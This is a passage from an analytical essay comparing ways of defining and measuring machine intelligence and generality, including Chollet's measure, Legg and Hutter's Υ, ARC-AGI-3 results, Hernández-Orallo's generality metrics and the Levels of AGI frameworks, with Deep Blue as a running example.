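In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Yuri Gurevich (2024) likes Chollet's idea but doubts the mathematics. He points out that Chollet's fractions depend heavily on the language used to measure program length. If 1 bit of a 100-bit program is missing, the generalisation difficulty is 1/100. In a language that adds a million bits to every length, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1. We could agree on one language, but the lengths would still be uncomputable, and Gurevich adds that no computable function can even approximate them to within a fixed margin. He thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on this formalism, which can still serve as inspiration.

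Gurevich also asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner, who replied that Chollet does have a model but asked what phenomenon in the world it corresponds to. Valiant doubted that any model could match the broad everyday idea of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his does. He says many definitions may be valid and offers his as a useful guide for research.

The formula also ignores computing time. A perfect chess player can be written as a very short program, so anyone who knows the rules already has nearly all the information in the shortest solution. Whatever they then work out over years of study adds almost nothing to their score. Chollet lists efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions, but the formula measures only information.

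The score also depends on the choice of scope. A machine that could learn any chess variant from a few games, and nothing else, would score high if the scope contained only chess variants. The formula measures how efficiently a system learns across the chosen scope of tasks, not how broad that scope is. Goldfeder and colleagues' goal of learning new skills quickly does not specify breadth either, and some researchers measure it separately.

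### Limited knowledge and resources

Pei Wang's 1995 definition also excludes the giant table. Wang defines intelligence as an agent's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". The table never lacks knowledge of the situations it covers, and AIXI has unlimited computing power, so neither qualifies. Deep Blue meets only part of the definition, because it had to choose moves in limited time but didn't adapt.

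Legg and Hutter quote Wang and other researchers who include limited resources in their definitions of intelligence, and argue that this requirement is either superfluous or wrong. If limits are unavoidable, every agent has them and a definition needn't mention them. If they aren't, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. Legg and Hutter suggest that the requirement may be merely superfluous in the other definitions, so they seem to consider it wrong in Wang's.

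Legg and Hutter's reply answers a requirement to economise on computing power, but not Wang's point about knowledge, because even an infinitely fast computer can't tell an agent about things it has never observed. Υ partly allows for this. Legg and Hutter note that it tests how quickly an agent learns from past data, since a slow learner misses rewards, and that one might call a fast learner "data efficient". So Υ and Chollet's measure both penalise slow learning. They differ over built-in knowledge, which counts the same as any other source of reward under Υ.

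### AlphaZero: the learner or what it learned?

Both measures require us to decide what counts as the system. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, shows why this can be difficult. Its designers gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and it learned each game by playing against itself. The learning procedure was the same, but each game had its own neural network, and the chess network couldn't play Go. In 2019, a successor called MuZero learned to predict the results of its moves without being given the rules. It learned dozens of Atari video games as well as the three board games, again with a separate network for each.

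If we score AlphaZero's finished chess player, we are scoring a specialist much like Deep Blue, except in how it acquired its knowledge. Adding the finished shogi and Go players, with a dispatcher to choose among them, makes a small collection of specialists. If we instead score the learning procedure, we are scoring a system that can produce a new specialist when someone gives it the rules of another suitable game.

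In Chollet's terms, AlphaZero's training procedure is the learner, and the finished players are skill programs, which have skill but no intelligence of their own. Chollet was still unimpressed by the procedure. He wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. AlphaZero also needed tens of millions of games to learn chess, far more than any person could play.

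Under Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent is any rule for choosing actions, so either a finished player or the procedure that trains it can be tested. A finished chess player that never changes would score about as badly as Deep Blue. The learning procedure would start as a beginner in each environment and improve during the test. MuZero's procedure suits such a test better than AlphaZero's, which needs to be given the rules, because Υ's environments don't come with them. Υ also sets no limit on thinking time, so once MuZero had learned how an environment worked, it could practise in its own model for years between actions without losing any reward.

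### ARC-AGI-3

The most direct current test of Chollet's view comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small, turn-based video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to find out what these actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

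The designers tried to limit the value of preparation. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic ideas such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. Each game must also differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. As a rough check, the designers consider two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions. A bundle of specialists for the published games should therefore help little with the private ones.

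The score depends on how many actions the player takes, because Chollet's foundation wants to measure how much experience a system needs. Thinking between actions does not affect the score. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels count for more, and the penalty for exceeding the baseline is quadratic, so a player that takes twice as many actions as the baseline should get about a quarter of the credit.

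People can solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the semi-private games, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
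|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model write notes and choose which to carry forward, but doesn't keep the model's earlier reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve that reasoning between turns and condense long histories. OpenAI had already found that these two features made a large difference to an earlier model (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI, 2026).

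The Standard score is better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

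With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence of adaptability within games of this kind. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could solve the games, and Astra proved that wrong. But ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent, because the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

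The test also leaves out priors, a large part of Chollet's formula. It measures experience by counting actions, but it doesn't measure what a system knew beforehand, and a language model starts with vastly more knowledge than the games require. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a test of this kind shouldn't be used to compare systems whose built-in knowledge goes beyond what the test assumes. His foundation also suspects that developers' training data covered the earlier ARC tests so densely that models had little left to work out. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Private games make this kind of preparation harder, but we still can't tell from them how much of Astra's success came from knowledge it already had.

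ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on screen. The human players had no such tools, so their results aren't comparable with these runs. But the runs show a general system making its own specialists as it discovers what a game requires, whereas Deep Blue's engineers had to do that work for it.

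## Can breadth be measured separately from ability?

Υ sums up everything an agent can do in one number, so a low score could mean the agent does many things badly or one thing very well. Several researchers have tried to measure breadth and ability separately. Most start from tests of human intelligence, where Legg and Hutter also found much of their support for the idea that intelligence is general.

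### The g factor

In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He devised an early form of factor analysis, a method for finding hidden quantities that could explain such correlations. He found that a single factor accounted for much of the variation between people, and he called it g, for "general".

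Hernández-Orallo (2018) argues in *I.G* that g describes a population, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of how general one mind is. Psychologists can estimate a g score for one person, but the score doesn't show whether that person's results were similar across tests. In his example, two agents take five tests. One scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, while the other gets full marks on four tests and zero on the fifth. Both average 0.8, but the first looks more general.

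Psychologists also disagree about what causes the correlations. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson showed that they could arise without any general ability if each test draws on many small, independent abilities and any two tests share some of them. A later proposal is that abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as a child develops.

Hernández-Orallo adds another possible cause of correlated test scores. If each person could solve every problem up to some personal limit of difficulty and none beyond it, scores would correlate strongly even if nobody had designed the tests to agree. But correlated scores don't prove that people are general in this way, because scores would also correlate if people differed only in how often they made random mistakes.

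*Defining Intelligence* applies g to machines by describing artificial general intelligence as reflecting the shared variance in AI systems' performance. This raises a problem that psychologists don't have, because anyone can copy a program. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) points out that adding enough copies of a specialist to a population makes the other agents begin to look like the special ones. For example, adding a thousand copies of Deep Blue would change the statistics even though every machine's abilities stayed the same.

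### Success against difficulty

No finite agent can solve everything, so a useful measure of breadth has to allow for some failures. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, compare two calculators. One can multiply only even numbers, and we wouldn't call it general. The other is an ordinary calculator, which runs out of digits on some multiplications, but we still think of it as general for multiplication because it fails only on the difficult ones.

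An "agent characteristic curve" plots an agent's success against the difficulty of the tasks. The curve of a fully general agent stays at 100% up to some difficulty and then drops straight to zero. A specialist's curve has no such drop, because at any given difficulty the specialist solves some tasks and fails others.

Suppose there are eight tasks, two at each of four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Specialist solves | Generalist solves |
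|---|---|---|
| 1 | one of two | both |
| 2 | one of two | both |
| 3 | one of two | neither |
| 4 | one of two | neither |
| **Average success** | **50%** | **50%** |

The 2018 formula for generality is

generality = 1 / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²)

where σ₁² is the variance of the agent's results at difficulty 1, and so on. We count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. At each level the specialist averages 1/2, and each of its two results is 1/2 away from that average, so the variance is 1/4. The four variances add up to 1, and its generality is 1. The generalist's two results are the same at every level, so all its variances are zero and its generality is infinite.

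The formula must include difficulty to show this difference. A single variance across all eight tasks would be 1/4 for both agents.

#### General but weak

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn that generality does not measure ability. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and one that solves everything up to difficulty 2 both have infinite generality, even though the first is more capable. An agent that fails every task also has infinite generality, because its results never vary. Generality alone is therefore not an adequate measure of intelligence.

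The 2018 formula also has a stranger consequence. An agent that failed all four easy tasks and solved all four hard ones would have infinite generality too, since its two results at each level would again be the same. The definition in the 2021 paper corrects this. It uses two quantities:

- Capability, Ψ, is the area under the agent's curve.
- M is the same area with each part multiplied by its difficulty, so success on hard tasks makes M larger.

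The agent's spread is √(2M − Ψ²), and its generality is 1 divided by the spread. If each level in the example is one unit wide, all three agents have a capability Ψ of 2. The generalist has an M of 2, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. The specialist has an M of 4 and a generality of 0.5. The agent that solves only the hard tasks has an M of 6 and a generality of about 0.35, the lowest of the three.

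#### Deep Blue's curve

To apply these formulas to Deep Blue, we can imagine 20 levels of difficulty with 1,000 tasks at each. Deep Blue solves only chess, which is one of the tasks at the top level. The 2018 formula gives it a generality of about 1,000, compared with 1 for the specialist in the smaller example, because almost all of Deep Blue's results are failures and so vary little.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoid this with a normalised version of generality, which adjusts for the agent's capability. It runs from −1, for an agent that succeeds only on the hardest tasks, to 1, for an agent that succeeds on every task up to some difficulty and fails on every harder one. An agent whose success is unrelated to difficulty gets 0. Deep Blue gets about −0.97, which identifies it as an extreme specialist. Υ can't identify specialists, because an agent with modest abilities in many environments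 could have the same Υ as Deep Blue.

But capability doesn't reflect how well Deep Blue plays chess. Deep Blue's capability is only 0.001 on a scale that goes up to 20, because the curve shows average success at each level, and Deep Blue fails 999 of the 1,000 tasks at the top. Its skill at chess appears only as a tiny bump at the far end of the curve. So even a measure that separates capability from generality can give a low capability score to a system that is exceptional at one task, if it defines capability as an average over many tasks.

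### People, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated capability and normalised generality for people, animals and machines on a variety of tests. These are some of the results:

| Test | Subjects | Where the difficulty ratings came from | Mean normalised generality | Correlation between generality and capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
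| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted images | People, macaques, neural networks | Amount of distortion | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | Number of smells | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical problems | 53 orangutans | The orangutans' own results | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Video games | 23 programs | The programs' own results | 0.78 | 0.02 |

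The last two averages are high partly because of how the researchers rated difficulty. They ranked the subjects' results and treated reaching a higher rank as a harder task. Anyone who beats most of the group also beats a few of them, so success on the hard tasks guarantees success on the easy ones.

The closest things to Deep Blue in the data are two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions in letter series. They performed very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed this kind of pattern but failed simple ones that followed another. A third program, MagicHaskeller, which was not designed for letter series, came out near the middle of the human group on both performance and generality.

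On the image test, each subject saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects the picture showed. People had the highest capability and generality. People and macaques always got more than 60% of the least distorted images right, while none of the six neural networks did so consistently. However, the test covered only a narrow range of difficulties, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect this may have produced the very high correlation between generality and capability.

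The rats had to tell a new smell from one they had already met, with up to 72 smells to remember. Their success rate changed little as the number of smells grew, so that number was little help in predicting whether a rat would succeed. Researchers often assume instead that an animal does this perfectly until its memory is full and then fails.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems they tested, none of which was a modern language model. But in a test made up of simple reward-learning environments, Q-learning programs were about as capable as people and more general, which fits Legg and Hutter's doubts about how well people would score on Υ.

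#### Does ability cost generality?

Spearman found that the correlations between tests were weaker among people of higher ability. The average correlation was 0.78 in a group of low ability and 0.47 in a group of normal ability. If greater ability generally meant less generality, we might expect the most capable agents in the table to be the most specialised.

The correlations in the last column give little support to this idea, since most are close to zero and the larger ones are positive. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had found similar results in two collections of video games. The correlation between ability and generality was −0.16 for about 40 learning methods on old Atari games and −0.03 for 23 programs in a general game-playing competition. They took this as reassurance that the field had not been making progress by giving up generality. The weak correlations also help explain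 why ability and generality need separate measurements, since knowing one told them almost nothing about the other.

These results concern breadth within one kind of test. A program that can handle many video games may still be unable to read, so the correlations can't show what it would take to add an entirely different ability.

### What makes a task difficult for a machine?

Every number in this approach depends on the difficulty ratings. One way to rate a task is to count how many agents in some population solve it. The ratings then depend on the population, which makes them awkward to apply to a machine whose strengths are so unlike ours.

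For most people, recognising a chess piece is trivial and beating Kasparov is practically impossible. If we rate difficulty by how hard people find each task, Deep Blue fails the easy task and solves the hard one, so its normalised generality is very low. If we instead use a group of chess computers with no cameras, chess becomes the easy task and recognising a piece the hard one. Deep Blue then solves everything up to a low level of difficulty and nothing above it, as a weak generalist would.

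Measured generality also depends on the choice of tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their method to computer chess tournaments by treating each opponent as a task and using the opponent's final score as the task's difficulty. At Reykjavik in 2005, the winner, Zappa, drew with the last-place program, Fute, and beat every other opponent. Failing to beat the weakest opponent tends to lower generality. A program that never did this could be perfectly general among chess opponents even if it could only play chess.

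The other way to rate difficulty is to work it out from the task itself, as the researchers did with the mazes and the smells. For the letter series they used Levin's Kt, which counts a program's running time as well as its length, so it would not rate perfect chess as simple the way plain Kolmogorov complexity would. People also tended to do better on the letter series that Kt rated as easy.

But the same task can have several reasonable difficulty ratings. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species from the size of their petals and sepals. They first rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most like it belonged to other species. The most general program was then a kind of decision tree, and more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32. They then analyzed the same programs' answers again,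 this time rating difficulty by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. A different program came out as the most general, and the correlation changed to 0.11.

This is a milder version of the problem with Υ's reference machine. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think a universal measure of difficulty may be possible. Until someone finds one, anyone making a claim about an agent's generality should report the tasks and difficulty ratings it is based on.

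### Ability on one axis, breadth on another

Other researchers classify systems by generality instead of calculating it. In 2023 Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called Levels of AGI, with performance on one axis and generality on the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise its five levels of performance. An "emerging" system is roughly equal to an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Generality has only two values. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

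*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes an adapted version of the grid that lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo as "virtuoso narrow AI". Deep Blue beat the world champion, but a one-point win over six games is weak evidence that it was superhuman, meaning better than every human player.

That label keeps separate two facts that Υ combines into one score: Deep Blue was superb at chess, and chess was all it could do. The grid also avoids ranking π-basic, Legg and Hutter's table-keeping learner, above Deep Blue, a result that bothers many of their readers. π-basic would rate poorly at almost any task that skilled adults do. The grid doesn't require us to rank a virtuoso at one task against a competent performer at many, but anyone who wants to do so still has to decide how much weight to give breadth.

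#### Five levels of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel like the grid as a starting point, but they think generality comes in degrees. They propose five levels, with an extra level of zero for a system that can't perform any task:

| Level | What the system can handle | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
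| G.3 | Several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most domains of human thought | None |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None |

Deep Blue has no rating on the G scale, but it clearly belongs with AlphaGo at G.1. A single program that could play chess, shogi and Go would be at G.2, even if it only passed each game to one of three specialized programs. The levels therefore measure breadth rather than adaptability.

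*Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues grade systems by their minimum performance across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look at the number and variety of tasks a system masters. The second approach measures breadth more finely but loses some information about ability. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same level, although they describe Claude as more advanced.

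They also rate each system's autonomy, its effect on its surroundings and the complexity of its goals. These ratings help governments and developers decide what oversight a system needs. For instance, a general system, unlike a chess machine, can spread risks from one domain to another. But none of the ratings measures how well a system plays chess, so Deep Blue would have much the same profile as a weaker program that had still mastered the game.

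Measuring breadth also requires deciding where one domain ends and the next begins. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat driving as a single domain, although a self-driving car has to recognise objects, plan routes and balance safety against speed. If we counted these as separate domains, the car might reach a higher level of generality without gaining any new abilities.

### Profiles instead of levels

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a more detailed list of abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as versatile and proficient as those of a well-educated adult. Versatility corresponds to breadth and proficiency to depth.

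The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones such as induction, associative memory and spatial scanning. Hendrycks and colleagues test the narrow abilities separately because a system might pass a more general task by using a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. They combine the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means the system meets their definition.

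Ability profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5 show that the models lacked many core abilities despite their impressive results on difficult benchmarks. Other researchers have found similar unevenness within games. In Google's Game Arena, for example, the model with the highest chess rating lost money at poker. Unlike Υ or a label such as "general", a profile shows where a system is weak.

The total score again hides how a system's scores are spread across abilities. Suppose we test four abilities and weight them equally. A system that scores 100% on two and zero on the others gets 50% overall, and so does a system that scores 50% on all four. We need the profile to tell them apart, just as we needed the curves to tell the specialist from the generalist.

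Deep Blue would do very badly here because it can't take most of the tests. Its profile would be almost entirely blank, and its chess skill would hardly show because chess is not one of the listed abilities. In this respect, the label "virtuoso narrow" is more informative about Deep Blue than the profile is. The profile was designed to show how far a broad system is from human versatility, and it is a poor way to describe a specialist.

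The list of abilities also comes from studies of people, in whom a good memory and good reasoning may go with many other skills that nobody tested. A machine could have a separate program for each ability on the list and little else, so Legg and Hutter's objection to giving machines IQ tests applies here too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing efforts, including this one, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

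### Is generality all that evaluation needs?

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) suggest that researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They think that intelligence tests for AI assume that we want systems that do many things well, that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They argue that evaluation needs only the first assumption.

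Part of their evidence is that models that do better on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't reliably do better on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. This is a good reason not to use one kind of puzzle as a stand-in for usefulness. It is weaker evidence that intelligence isn't a real property, since people may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with the model's intelligence.

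They also describe three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot for the whole range of sports, another trains one only for handball and badminton, and the third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence". Only the first robot does well at everything. But Dhar and colleagues stipulate these results, so the story illustrates their view but adds little support for it. A robot with good general coordination might have learned all three sports faster.

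A bigger problem is that they give two definitions of generality. The first defines a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks, each with its own probability. Υ has the same form, with computable environments as the tasks and 2^(−K) as the weights. Anyone who adopts this definition can keep Legg and Hutter's formula and call the result generality. Deep Blue's low score would then be uncontroversial, but choosing the weights would be as difficult as before.

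Later in the paper they argue that an average can't be enough, because two systems with the same average may fail on different tasks, one on the trivial ones and the other only on the hardest. This is a strong argument, and it counts against their own first definition. Their second definition is 1 divided by the spread of the agent's curve, which they attribute to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. However, they calculate spread as the distance of an agent's successes from their average difficulty, which gives very different results. These are the scores for agents facing the eight tasks from the earlier example:

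| Agent | Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo | Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves one of two at every level | 1 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Solves only the four easy tasks | Infinite | Infinite | 1.22 |
| Solves only the four hard tasks | Infinite | 0.35 | 1.22 |
| Solves all eight tasks | Infinite | Infinite | 0.43 |

By the formula in the last column, an agent that can do everything is the least general of the four, and an agent that masters the easy tasks would become less general by learning the hard ones too. Dhar and colleagues can't have intended this, and using the 2021 formula would fix it. But the mistake makes it harder to accept their claim that generality is a more stable foundation than intelligence, because their paper contains two incompatible definitions of generality.

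Yudkowsky and Soares take nearly the opposite view. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that we are even further from pinning down generality than intelligence. They would call one mind more general than another if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, despite a wider range of complicated challenges, but they have no way to quantify the environments and challenges. Their caution seems justified, since two sensible measures of difficulty disagreed even about a task as simple as sorting iris flowers.

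We can still make some comparisons without a complete theory. Yudkowsky and Soares have no doubt that humans are more general than fruit flies. Normalised generality, the Levels of AGI grid, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels would all put Deep Blue at or near the narrow end, at least if people chose the tasks and rated their difficulty.

However, Yudkowsky and Soares judge generality by how much a system learns, while these schemes mostly record what it can already do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their experiments. They suggest extending the method by making each task a new skill to acquire and rating its difficulty by how much training and help the learner gets. Some skills also depend on others, as an animal has to recognise food before it can learn where to find it, so testers would need a map of which skills require which instead of a simple scale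 of difficulty. On a test like that, Deep Blue would have no bump at the end of its curve, because it never learned to play chess.
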